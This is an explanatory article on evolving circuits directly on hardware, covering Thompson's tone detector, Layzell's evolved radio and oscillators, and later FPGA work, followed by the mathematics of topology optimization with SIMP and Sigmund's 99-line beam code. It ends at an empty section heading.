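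By generation 650 the output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone and still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100 it held almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone. This was half of a solution and scored accordingly, since the output averaged 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone and 2.5 for the 10 kHz tone, which is half of the greatest possible difference.

At generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one, but the waveforms for both were now ragged. The difference between the average outputs had grown, and the score measured only that difference. The waveforms of generation 2,550 would, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the circuit behaved almost as it would at the end. The levels had reversed, so the output was low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only fault left was some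 rapid flickering during the fast tone. The last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and nothing visible changed in the remaining 900 generations.

The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed, with no delay that Thompson could see. According to Davidson, it was then fairly easy to continue the evolution until a circuit could distinguish the spoken words "go" and "stop".

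### Logic gates that were not doing logic

The intermediate waveforms look absurd because a digital chip should output only clean 0s and 1s. Each cell is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, so a slight rise in the input voltage near the middle of its range drives the output nearly all the way to one extreme, where it stays.

The two-state description fails if a cell's inputs change again before its output has reached an extreme. This can happen when a cell's output feeds back to its own input through other cells, because the output may start to alter the input while it is still changing. Digital designers therefore control when signals can travel round such a loop, usually with a clock. In some designs, neighbouring parts of the circuit instead signal to each other when they have finished.

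An engineer who follows these rules can ignore a good deal of physics that a logic diagram leaves out. The exact delay of each cell doesn't matter as long as it is short enough. The engineer can also ignore the voltages between 0 and 1, the small charges that collect on wires and transistors, the slight disturbance that one switching cell causes in the power supply of the next, and the differences between two chips of the same type.

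Thompson imposed none of the rules, so the program could connect any cell to its neighbours in any way, including in loops. A circuit could therefore use everything the logic diagram leaves out. Thompson points out that a person designing such a circuit on paper would need, at every stage, equations for how every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in it behaves and affects the others. An evolutionary algorithm on real hardware doesn't need the equations, because the chip produces the result they would predict.

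### Which cells mattered

The finished configuration was a tangle of loops with no visible modules. Thompson first removed from the diagram every cell and wire with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He kept any connection that could conceivably have an effect, even if the cell's logic function ignored that input, because nobody knew how such cells behave in a loop without a clock.

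The next step was to disable cells on the chip, because a path on a diagram doesn't show that a cell contributes anything. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and reran the fitness test for longer than during evolution, to detect small losses. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and picked another cell, gradually building up the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without.

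The procedure failed in the top left corner, where each cell had so little influence that the test missed the effect of clamping it. By the time the program had clamped all of these cells, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson finished that part by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change in case a rare spike appeared.

The result was a working circuit of 32 cells. A few of these, coloured grey in Thompson's diagram, had no path by which they could affect the output, and the first step had already removed them from the drawing. Yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson clamped them.

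Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner caused only a few unwanted pulses, or a short delay before the output responded to a new tone, but the circuit worked very badly when one grey cell at the bottom right was clamped. Two signals that the circuit used passed through this cell, but the output of its own logic function did not go to any other cell. In 1996 Thompson could only suggest that the grey cells influenced their immediate neighbours through the shared power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

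### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

The two training tones were well inside the range the circuit could handle. At a chip temperature of 31.2 °C, the output was a steady 5 volts for every frequency Thompson tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for every one below 1.6 kHz. Between those limits the output flickered, and it was low more of the time as the frequency fell. Nobody had specified this behavior, but it is a sensible way for a tone detector to treat frequencies that were not used in training.

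Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The circuit still responded to frequency, but heat moved the dividing line towards higher frequencies, so the output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, dropped to 0 for a small part of the time. Cold moved the line towards lower frequencies, and the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts.

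The chip's temperature had varied by about 5 °C either way during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly within that 10-degree range. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more, because the circuit could only measure time by the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all change with temperature. The narrow range is still a serious weakness for practical use. Davidson notes that ordinary microprocessors work from about −20 to 80 °C, and that a circuit that needs its own temperature control is no longer cheap or power-efficient.

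The remaining worry was that the circuit depended on peculiarities of the exact piece of silicon it evolved on. Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The original best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations in the new region, the best circuit was perfect again. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

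So the best circuit depended only a little on its location, and the population as a whole hardly depended on it. The 50 strings had become genetically similar before the scores began to rise, and the population then changed together like a single species. The strings still differed enough for at least one of them to suit a new piece of silicon. Encouraged by this, Thompson planned to evolve a circuit on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures.

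### A decision about something that is already over

When Davidson asked how the circuit worked, Thompson guessed that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the signal, which then interfered with the original. "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," he added. He and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell spent some of the following years trying to find out. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), they explained most of the circuit and showed that his guess was wrong.

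They first treated the circuit as if it were digital and drew it as a logic diagram with three parts, A, B and C. The diagram contains several loops that break digital design rules, so it could not fully explain the circuit, but it helped show how A and B behaved. Many of the gates were of a type whose output can be fixed by one input alone. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 whenever either input is 0. The circuit was wired so that whenever its input went high, a cascade of such gates cut every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds all the gates in those parts had settled to fixed values, and they stayed there until the input went low again.

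In this state, a multiplexer in Part C feeds its output back into itself. The signal takes about 9 nanoseconds to go around the loop and returns unchanged, so the loop holds its current value. The output of the whole circuit comes from Part C.

Thompson and Layzell then replaced the continuous tones with single pulses, which had not been used during the circuit's evolution. The circuit still responded correctly, with its output going high after one short high pulse and low after one long one. The length of the low stretches between pulses made no difference, as long as they lasted at least 200 nanoseconds. The circuit was therefore measuring how long the input stayed high, not its frequency. The input is high for 50 microseconds in each cycle of the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds in each cycle of the 1 kHz tone.

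The circuit's output changed only after the pulse had ended, and it reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds. The gates were active for the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse, or 0.004% of a 500-microsecond pulse, and then stayed at rest until it ended. No gate was switching to keep track of the time, yet the output still depended on how long the gates had been at rest.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tried several ways to detect activity in the circuit during the pulse. They measured its power consumption, which rises when gates switch, and it fell to its resting level. They also routed internal signals to the chip's outer pins one at a time. This sometimes upset the circuit or stopped it working, but for each loop they managed to observe at least one signal while the circuit could still tell long pulses from short ones, and they saw no activity. Some spikes might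 have been too brief to reach a pin, so they built a detector for them out of two spare cells, and it found none.

Next they simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a standard program for predicting circuit behaviour, trying many values for the delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit went quiet within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but it never told the pulses apart. They also built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips with the same relative delays, but that version did not work either. The design worked on the chip but failed in simulation, the reverse of the usual reality gap, because the simulation left out whatever physical effect the circuit was using.

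Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the record of the evolutionary run. They went back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on whether the pulse had been long or short. Its immediate predecessor's output always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, even though only the later one responded to frequency. The mutations had only changed details such as the source of an input that the cell's function ignored.

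In the final circuit, part A behaves much like that ancestor. When the input goes low, its loops are free again and start to oscillate in one of two ways. The two oscillations differ in their first 100 nanoseconds, and parts B and C turn that difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell were able to simulate this stage, and the simulation also explained the grey cells. These all lie on or beside the paths that carry signals from A to B and C, where timing is critical. Slightly changing the delays on those paths in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the grey cells on the chip.

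This account still doesn't explain what causes the difference in part A. Something in the chip changes slowly while all the gates are at rest, and it determines which oscillation the loops enter when they restart. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden switching activity, heat from the circuit's own operation, and metastability, in which a gate hovers for a time between 0 and 1. They guessed that a small charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip, but they could not say where. The temperature tests are consistent with a charge that leaks away but don't confirm it. Leakage in silicon increases steeply with heat, and a faster leak would move the dividing line to shorter pulses and higher frequencies.

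Thompson and Layzell concluded from their analysis that the circuit was very unlikely to fail suddenly after long use, even though they did not know how it kept time. A circuit made of loops can run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently, which a five-second test would never reveal. In this circuit, however, the high half of each wave forces all the gates back to the same fixed state, so no disturbance can build up from one cycle to the next.

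### What the retellings changed

The experiment became a popular story, and most people know a version like the one in Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007). In that version, the chip used 37 cells, five of them disconnected from the rest, and it could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five. According to the article, these cells most likely acted through magnetic flux.

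The claim about the five cells goes back at least to Davidson, who wrote that the circuit stopped working without them. In his paper, Thompson reported severe trouble for only one of the grey cells and minor faults for those in the corner. The number 37 comes from adding the five grey cells to 32, but Thompson gave 32 as the size of the whole working circuit, so that figure probably already includes them.

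Magnetism was only one possible explanation for the grey cells' influence. Thompson mentioned electromagnetic coupling in 1996 alongside the power supply wiring, and the later analysis traced the influence to small changes in delay but didn't establish what caused them. One retelling added "quantum weirdness", and a reader commenting on Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) asked where that had come from, since Thompson's paper doesn't mention quantum mechanics.

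Thompson and Layzell report that the circuit's performance was "degraded" on a different chip of the same type, but give no figure. The 7% loss is for a different region of the original chip. Many people believe that the circuit failed completely on every chip but one. Damn Interesting accurately says only that it did not work reliably on other chips of the same type, but a reader commenting below the article took this to mean that it worked on a single specimen.

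It is harder to judge whether the circuit was far smaller than anything a person could have designed. Davidson says it used less than a tenth of the components that a human designer would have used. Thompson claimed only that it probably took up much less silicon than a human design for the same problem would need, and admitted that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Neither describes a hand-designed circuit, built from the same cells under the same restrictions, to compare it with.

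## What else did evolved circuits depend on, and could they be made to work elsewhere?

Thompson's tone detector kept time through some slow change inside its own chip. Other circuits evolved at Sussex depended on things outside the circuit, including the laboratory's PCs and measuring instruments. Paul Layzell evolved them on a test bed he built because FPGAs were hard to study. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complains that an FPGA's manufacturer decides its basic components and how they connect, and that test instruments can reach only a small part of the chip. Simulators didn't suit him either, because their transistor models are designed for the arrangements engineers normally use.

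### Ten transistors and no capacitor

The evolvable motherboard is a triangular grid of electronic switches with sockets for small boards that carry the components. It has just enough switches to allow every possible connection between the components, and a PC can set them all in less than a millisecond. Each switch is itself a semiconductor device that acts like a small resistor with a little capacitance and inductance, so it can become a working part of the circuit.

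In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how Layzell used the board to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a resistor and a capacitor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to make on a chip, so manufacturers attach them externally at some expense. Layzell wanted a precise 25 kHz oscillator made from ten transistors and no capacitors.

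Evolving an oscillator is harder with transistors than with logic gates. A loop of gates will usually oscillate on its own, but a network of transistors does so only if its voltages and currents are just right, which almost never happens by chance. In his first attempts Layzell rewarded only oscillation, so the search had no partial successes to improve on. He then changed the fitness function to also reward a large output signal, even if it was only noise.

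To measure the frequency, he used a converter that turned it into a steady voltage, with 3 volts for 25 kHz. The program took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart, so each test lasted 2 milliseconds. If the average frequency was 60 Hz or less, the circuit scored only for amplitude, because the converter might be picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. Above 60 Hz, it also earned a bonus that grew as the frequency approached 25 kHz. The bonus also depended on steadiness, measured as the ratio of the lowest reading to the highest, which is 1 for a constant frequency and 0.67 for readings that vary between 20 and 30 kHz.

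The converter was there to prevent aliasing, in which a fast oscillation can look like a slow one because the signal is sampled too rarely. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs paper on oscillators evolved on FPGAs, reports this error. Its circuits satisfied the fitness function by running at a multiple of the target frequency, which the test measured as the target frequency.

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced an oscillator with a frequency within 1% of 25 kHz and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Nobody worked out exactly how these circuits produced that frequency. Thompson had earlier evolved a slow oscillator in simulation that combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, and the difference between them set the slow frequency. An oscilloscope showed that a typical circuit from Layzell's runs did not work this way. Bird and Layzell report that a simulation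 with all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit failed to oscillate. They suspected that the switches played an important part, but could not probe inside them.

The oscillators also depended on the individual transistors. When the experimenters replaced these with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. The Bell Labs oscillators were also sensitive to temperature and to the piece of silicon they ran on, so the problem was not limited to the motherboard or to Sussex.

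### The evolved radio

Some circuits scored well without being oscillators, because the fitness function rewarded amplification and they were amplifying some signal. On an oscilloscope, their output measured only 10 to 50 millivolts, below the 100 millivolts that counted as success, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuit was picking up radio waves from the PCs in the laboratory. Over the 2 milliseconds of a test, the signals were apparently steady enough to pass for an oscillation and receive the frequency bonus. The oscilloscope showed the output for longer, which made the fluctuation obvious.

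A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, or the faint signal is lost. The copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which served as the input. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched an earthed object. Only a circuit with an extremely high input resistance responds to the charge on a body in this way.

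The hand test supports the account of the input but doesn't show where the signals came from. Bird and Layzell write that the circuits "seem" to have amplified radio signals, and they don't mention switching off the PCs to check. Their explanation is still the most likely. The word "radio" is an overstatement, though, for an aerial and an amplifier that picked up interference.

The radio failed as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell valued it because the circuit picked up radio signals even though nobody had given it a sensor. In a simulation, the programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach a circuit and what each one does. A simulation of ten transistors would not have included the PC across the room, so a search inside it could never have found this solution.

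They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sense in a similar way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest and dissolved where the current stopped. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which let the threads grow further. Vibration affected their growth. In about half a day, Pask trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

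### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of the switches

In some of Layzell's earlier experiments, the circuits stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was measuring them with. An oscilloscope lets a tiny current through to ground, like a 10-million-ohm resistor, and these circuits needed that path. Layzell confirmed this by simulating one of them with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope and finding that it worked.

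Some of the evolved oscillators worked perfectly until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, which made them stop. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but a tiny disturbance evidently still got through. The oscillators did not need the iron itself, since the same circuit started up when the experimenters reloaded it, whether the iron was on or off.

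The circuit started oscillating only if the PC set the motherboard's switches in the same order as during evolution. Setting them in a different order produced the same connections but no oscillation. Bird and Layzell thought the original order left some initial condition, such as a charge, that started the oscillation. If so, the disturbance from the mains probably stopped it by upsetting a state that only reloading the circuit could restore.

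The genotype specified which switches to close, but the circuits that scored well also depended on the board's wiring, the measuring instrument and what had happened in the previous few milliseconds, none of which appears on a circuit diagram.

### Testing on several chips at once

One remedy, which Thompson had in mind after the tone detector, is to test every candidate on several chips at different temperatures. The tests can also vary the supply voltage. A circuit that relies on a peculiarity of one chip then does badly on the others, and selection removes it.

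Thompson took up this approach in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He used the term "operational envelope" for the range of conditions that a circuit has to tolerate, and "Evolvatron" for the apparatus that reproduced samples of those conditions. Thompson and Layzell returned to the problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

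If Thompson had tested every candidate for the tone detector at every combination of three temperatures and three supply voltages, the two-week run would have taken about 130 days, not counting the time a chip needs to heat up and cool down. Testing several chips at once, each held at a different temperature, avoids most of the delay, but each chip then needs its own equipment.

In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) objected that testing every candidate across the full range of operating conditions was practical only in simple cases. They worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), where a circuit has to qualify for space across wide ranges of temperature, supply voltage and radiation. They added that a circuit that works on the chips used for testing may not work on the next one. A wider test also covers only the conditions somebody thought to vary, which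 would probably not include the presence of a soldering iron.

### Scoring in simulation and in hardware

Adrian Stoica's group proposed combining tests in a simulator with tests on a chip. A circuit that has to work in both can't exploit errors in the simulator's model or effects that the model omits. The group called this mixtrinsic evolution, a blend of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", and described two versions. In the combined version, every candidate runs in both settings, and its score is the average. In the complementary version, the program sends each candidate to one or the other at random. Any lineage that lasts several generations will then almost certainly have to pass both tests.

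They tried it on their own chip, a field-programmable transistor array, in which electronic switches connect individual transistors instead of ready-made logic cells. The task was to evolve an AND gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are high. Each run used 30 candidates and 30 generations.

The group loaded two of the best circuits scored only in simulation onto the chip. One worked, but the one with the highest score did not. The circuit they present from scoring only in hardware worked on the chip but failed in the simulator. They did five mixed runs of each version, and the best six circuits of the last generation behaved similarly on the chip and in the simulator.

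The results show that mixed scoring can produce circuits that behave the same in the simulator and on the chip, but the evidence is limited to ten runs with an AND gate, which is a very simple target. Stoica and colleagues also expected such circuits to move more easily to other chips, since they use only properties that the model describes, but these experiments did not test that. Another reason they wanted the simulator and chip to match was that engineers could then use the simulator to explore a circuit under conditions that nobody had tested on the chip.

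Some circuits evolved purely in hardware were not tied to one chip. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues had earlier compared evolution in simulation with evolution on a transistor array, and the circuits they evolved on the array stayed stable when moved to different chips.

Mixed scoring also gives up what attracted Thompson to real hardware. His tone detector never worked in a simulator, so this method would have eliminated it. Stoica and colleagues recognized the conflict and also tried the reverse, dividing a circuit's hardware score by its simulation score. As intended, their preliminary runs produced circuits that worked on the chip but not in simulation.

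### Evolving again in the heat

JPL could also avoid the need for a robust circuit by evolving a new one whenever conditions changed. *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes experiments with this approach, intended for places like Venus, whose surface is hotter than 460 °C. At 27 °C, the team evolved a rectifier, a circuit that passes one half of a wave and blocks the other. They then heated the chip with a jet of hot air until, at 280 °C, the output lost its correct shape.

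They restarted the search at that temperature, and it found a different circuit that worked. The new circuit's error, as measured by the fitness function, was about 6,000, compared with 4,500 for the original circuit at room temperature and 100,000 for an average random circuit. The group recovered an amplifier at 245 °C and filters at 230 °C in the same way. Many of the tests took under two milliseconds, so a whole run took about 20 seconds.

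This turns the dependence on local conditions into an advantage, because the circuit only has to work where it is. But Keymeulen and colleagues acknowledged that the processor running the search stayed at room temperature in these experiments. On Venus it would be as hot as the circuit. They suggested that engineers could instead find good configurations before launch and store them in memory.

### The same experiments on a modern chip

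Thompson's experiments depended on Xilinx's XC6200 chips, which were unusual because Xilinx had published what every configuration bit did. Xilinx then discontinued the series, and manufacturers kept the formats of later FPGAs secret, often with encryption, so experimenters could no longer evolve the bits directly. This changed in 2015, when Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser presented their reverse-engineered description of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA. Their open-source toolkit, Project IceStorm, targets this chip because its layout is simple and regular.

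Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to repeat another of Thompson's experiments, evolving an oscillator that produces one pulse per millisecond. They gave the search 96 logic blocks and no clock. A microcontroller counted the output's pulses for one second, and the score was 1/|*f* − *n*|, where *f* is the desired number of pulses and *n* the number counted. A circuit that is off by 100 pulses scores 0.01, and one off by a single pulse scores 1.

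The test counted pulses without measuring their spacing, and the best circuit reached the maximum score within 100 generations even though its output was hardly a regular oscillation. The voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the count varied by as much as 100 pulses a second.

Whitley and colleagues then loaded the circuit into three other chips of the same model. Two produced no measurable output, and the third oscillated at about 30 kHz, roughly thirty times too fast. For comparison, they had hand-built a simple oscillator by connecting all the blocks in a chain. Its frequency varied by only about 6% across four chips, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, so ordinary differences between chips affected the evolved circuit far more.

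Temperature had a similarly drastic effect. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero. At 7 °C the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up. It recovered fully both times. This is only one unstable circuit, but it was far more sensitive to temperature than Thompson's tone detector.

Slow loading was another obstacle. Each candidate took about 3.5 seconds to load, so a run as long as Thompson's would have spent ten days on loading alone. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a method that loads candidates more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches. The method was used to evolve a new tone discriminator on an iCE40, so the ability to tell the tones apart without the usual parts was not unique to one 1990s chip. In *Reduction of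 Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) shortened the configuration file for an evolved circuit by more than 70% by leaving out redundant data. They estimate that this would save over 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 candidates.

Hobbyists can now afford the equipment. *BitstreamEvolution*, the open-source program that grew out of work by Whitley and colleagues, needs only an iCE40 board, an Arduino microcontroller and a Linux PC.

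### Why the field shrank, and what remains

Whitley and colleagues blame the decline mainly on the loss of the XC6200, but note that other researchers gave different reasons, such as how long the tests took and how hard it was to evolve anything larger. The loss of the chip explains well why this kind of experiment stopped when it did, but not as well why so little followed once the iCE40 was open. The 2022 paper on the tone discriminator describes earlier attempts as promising but limited to very basic tasks, and its own achievement was to reproduce a result from 1996.

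A simpler, commercial objection is that a manufacturer needs a design that works on every copy of a chip. Whitley and colleagues accept that this is why most evolutionary circuit design now takes place in simulation.

Evolution on real hardware remains useful where each device can have its own solution. Whitley and colleagues cite a Japanese group that used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust the clock timing of individual chips after manufacture, which compensated for small differences between them. *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) applies the idea to a circuit that turns lopsided electrical pulses into symmetrical ones. The right settings depend on how quickly the incoming pulses decay, so the circuit searches for new settings during operation when its output quality drops.

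Circuits without a clock are also used in machine learning. In reservoir computing, an engineer feeds a signal into a fixed, tangled network and trains only the weights that combine its outputs. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes evolving the network's logic functions as well, on a low-cost board with a modern Xilinx chip. Some of the chip's logic tables can be changed while it runs, so each change no longer requires hours or days of recompiling, and a complete experiment takes hours to days.

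Early researchers also hoped that evolvable hardware could recover from faults, but an evolutionary search has to start afresh for every damaged circuit. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) replaces the search with a neural network trained on many circuits to repair damaged ones. It recovered from more than 99.99% of the memory errors in its tests, including error patterns up to five times as large as those in its training.

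## How does topology optimization arrive at the shape of a part?

Thompson had to score his circuits on a real chip, but engineers can calculate quite accurately how a metal bracket bends under a modest load. The same calculation gives the slopes that a gradient method needs, and topology optimization uses them to design structural parts. *Topology Optimization of an MBB Beam*, a tutorial from the simulation software maker COMSOL, describes the problem as finding the distribution of a limited amount of material that makes a structure stiffest under given loads.

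The usual measure of stiffness is compliance, the force on a part multiplied by the distance the loaded point moves in the direction of the force. If 100 newtons push a shelf down by 2 mm, its compliance is 0.2 newton-metres. A lower compliance means a stiffer part.

### Frames of least weight

The theory is older than computers. The Melbourne engineer Michell (1904), in *The Limits of Economy of Material in Frame-structures*, asked how little material a frame of bars needs to carry given forces. If the material can safely take a stress *P* in either tension or compression, a bar of length *l* carrying a force *f* needs a cross-section of |*f*|/*P* and a volume of *l*|*f*|/*P*. The lightest frame is therefore the one with the smallest sum of length times force, Σ*l*|*f*|.

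To find a lower limit for that sum, Michell imagined deforming the whole region around the frame slightly, so that no line in it became longer or shorter by more than a small fraction ε. The loads move with the region and do some work, δ*W*, which is the same for every frame that carries those loads. Within a frame, this work equals the sum of each bar's force times its change in length, and no bar changes by more than ε*l*. Therefore

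Σ*l*|*f*| ≥ δ*W*/ε

for every possible frame. If every tie in a frame stretches by exactly ε and every strut shortens by exactly ε, the two sides are equal and no other frame can be lighter. In most frames of this kind, the ties and struts lie along two families of curves that cross at right angles.

One of Michell's examples is a beam with supports a distance 2*a* apart and a force *F* halfway between them. The best frame has a quarter-circle arc above the load and another below it, spokes running from the load to both arcs, and straight bars from the ends of the arcs to the supports. Its volume is (1 + π/2)*Fa*/*P*, or about 2.57*Fa*/*P*. Nobody could build it exactly, because it has infinitely many spokes, but a diamond of six bars at its best height needs only 10% more, or 2.83*Fa*/*P*. Restricting the space has a larger effect than restricting the number of bars, since the minimum volume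 rises by 22% if the frame has to stay on one side of the line between the supports.

### From boundaries to densities

Michell's condition gives exact answers for only a few simple cases. By the 1980s, computers could improve a part of any shape by moving its boundary, but this could not create a hole in a part that started without one. Each change of shape also usually required dividing the part again into finite elements, the small pieces whose deformation the program calculates.

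Bendsøe and Kikuchi (1988), in *Generating Optimal Topologies in Structural Design Using a Homogenization Method*, avoided both problems by not describing a boundary. They started with a simple block of space, marked the loads and supports on it, and filled it with an imaginary porous material whose density could vary between 0 and 1 across the block. The elements stay fixed, and the program changes only their densities. A hole appears wherever the density falls to zero, so the number of holes can change during the calculation. Bendsøe and Kikuchi regarded the result as a rough draft, with a conventional boundary optimization to follow that would smooth the edges.

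Their program derived the stiffness of the porous material from the size of its microscopic holes. Sigmund (2001), in *A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab*, calls this cumbersome and points out that nobody can build the resulting structures because the holes have no definite size. Most later programs use a simpler relation between density and stiffness. According to Rozvany, Bendsøe suggested it in 1989, and Rozvany and his colleagues later named it SIMP, for Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization.

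In SIMP, an element with density *x* has the stiffness

*E* = *xᵖE*₀,

where *E*₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and the power *p* is usually 3. The full problem is to choose the densities *x*₁, *x*₂, … that minimize the compliance

*c* = **F**ᵀ**U** = Σ *x*ₑ*ᵖ* **u**ₑᵀ**k**₀**u**ₑ

while satisfying three conditions:

- **KU** = **F** (the part is in equilibrium)
- *V*(*x*) = *f V*₀ (the material fills a chosen fraction *f* of the available space)
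- 0.001 ≤ *x*ₑ ≤ 1

Here **F** lists the forces on the corners of all the elements, **U** lists how far those corners move, and **K** is the stiffness matrix that relates the two. The sum adds the contributions of the individual elements, where **u**ₑ lists the movements of one element's corners and **k**₀ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element. The lowest density is slightly above zero because the equations can become unsolvable if an element has no stiffness.

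### Why the grey disappears

Nobody can make a bracket out of material with a density of 0.4, so the finished design should consist of solid and empty elements. The power *p* favors such designs. With *p* = 3, an element at half density uses half the material but has only (1/2)³ = 1/8 of the stiffness. Two such elements side by side have a quarter of the stiffness of a solid one, so moving all their material into one of them makes the pair four times as stiff. The formula permits intermediate densities, but under a volume limit they add little stiffness for the material they use, and the program gradually eliminates most of them.

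Critics objected that no real material obeys such a law. Sigmund replies that he and Bendsøe proved in 1999 that a porous material can have these properties if *p* is high enough, at least 3 for an ordinary metal. With a lower *p*, the formula would give half-dense elements more stiffness than any real perforated material could have.

The penalty also makes the problem harder. With *p* = 1, stiffness is proportional to density, as in a flat sheet of varying thickness, and the calculation is certain to find the best possible answer. With *p* = 3, it can get stuck at a local optimum. Programmers often reduce this risk by starting at *p* = 1 and raising the power in small steps. COMSOL still warns that the solutions are not necessarily the best possible, but suggests that this may matter little in practice.

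### One iteration on a beam

Sigmund's paper contains a complete program, 99 lines long, which he wrote for teaching. Its standard example is a beam that rests on supports at its two ends and carries a load in the middle of its top edge. The two halves are mirror images, so the program calculates only one. The user types

top(60,20,0.5,3.0,1.5)

which asks for a grid of 60 × 20 square elements, half filled with material, with *p* = 3 and a filter radius of 1.5 element widths. All 1,200 densities start at 0.5. This uniform grey beam is a bad design, with half the material of a solid block and one eighth of its stiffness.

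The program first solves **KU** = **F** to find how the beam deforms. The grid has 61 × 21 = 1,281 corners, each of which can move horizontally and vertically. The supports and the symmetry line prevent 22 of these movements, which leaves 2,540 unknowns.

It then needs the slope of the compliance for each density, which engineers call the sensitivity. Changing a density alters both the stiffness matrix and the movements, so this seems to require a new solution for every element. A short calculation shows that it doesn't. The forces are fixed, so differentiating **KU** = **F** gives **K**′**U** + **KU**′ = 0, where the dash means the rate of change with one density. The rate of change of compliance is therefore

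*c*′ = **F**ᵀ**U**′ = **U**ᵀ**KU**′ = −**U**ᵀ**K**′**U**.

The unknown **U**′ has dropped out. Since a density affects only its own element's part of **K**, this becomes

∂*c*/∂*x*ₑ = −*p x*ₑ*ᵖ*⁻¹ **u**ₑᵀ**k**₀**u**ₑ.

The first step already provides everything on the right, so the program gets all 1,200 slopes from one solution. Changing the densities one at a time would take 1,201 solutions. Sigmund dismisses genetic algorithms, a type of evolutionary algorithm, as impractical for this task because they need thousands of evaluations even with few elements.

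The minus sign means that extra material always makes the beam stiffer. The benefit is greatest in elements that are already dense and deform strongly under the load.

Next, a filter replaces each element's slope with a weighted average over nearby elements, which also takes their densities into account. The weight is 1.5 minus the distance between centres, so the element itself has a weight of 1.5, the four elements that share an edge with it have 0.5 each, and the four diagonal ones have about 0.09 each. The filter prevents checkerboard patterns, which are a numerical artefact, and stops the design from changing completely when the user chooses a finer grid.

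The last step updates the densities. For each element the program calculates

*B*ₑ = (−∂*c*/∂*x*ₑ)/λ

and multiplies the density by √*B*ₑ. The number λ acts as a price for material. If an element's benefit is above the price, *B*ₑ is greater than 1 and the element gains density, and if it is below the price, the element loses some. The program adjusts λ until the total amount of material is exactly half the space. No density may change by more than 0.2 at once.

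Suppose one element has *B*ₑ = 4 and another has *B*ₑ = 0.04. The formula would take the first from 0.5 to 1 and the second from 0.5 to 0.1, but the limit stops them at 0.7 and 0.3. The two elements began equally stiff, but their stiffnesses are now 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3³ = 0.027, a ratio of nearly 13. If both continue in the same direction, the next iteration brings them to 0.9 and 0.1, and the ratio is 729. The load shifts towards the stiffer element, which then receives still more material. Small differences in the first calculation can therefore determine where a bar forms.

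### From a blur to a truss

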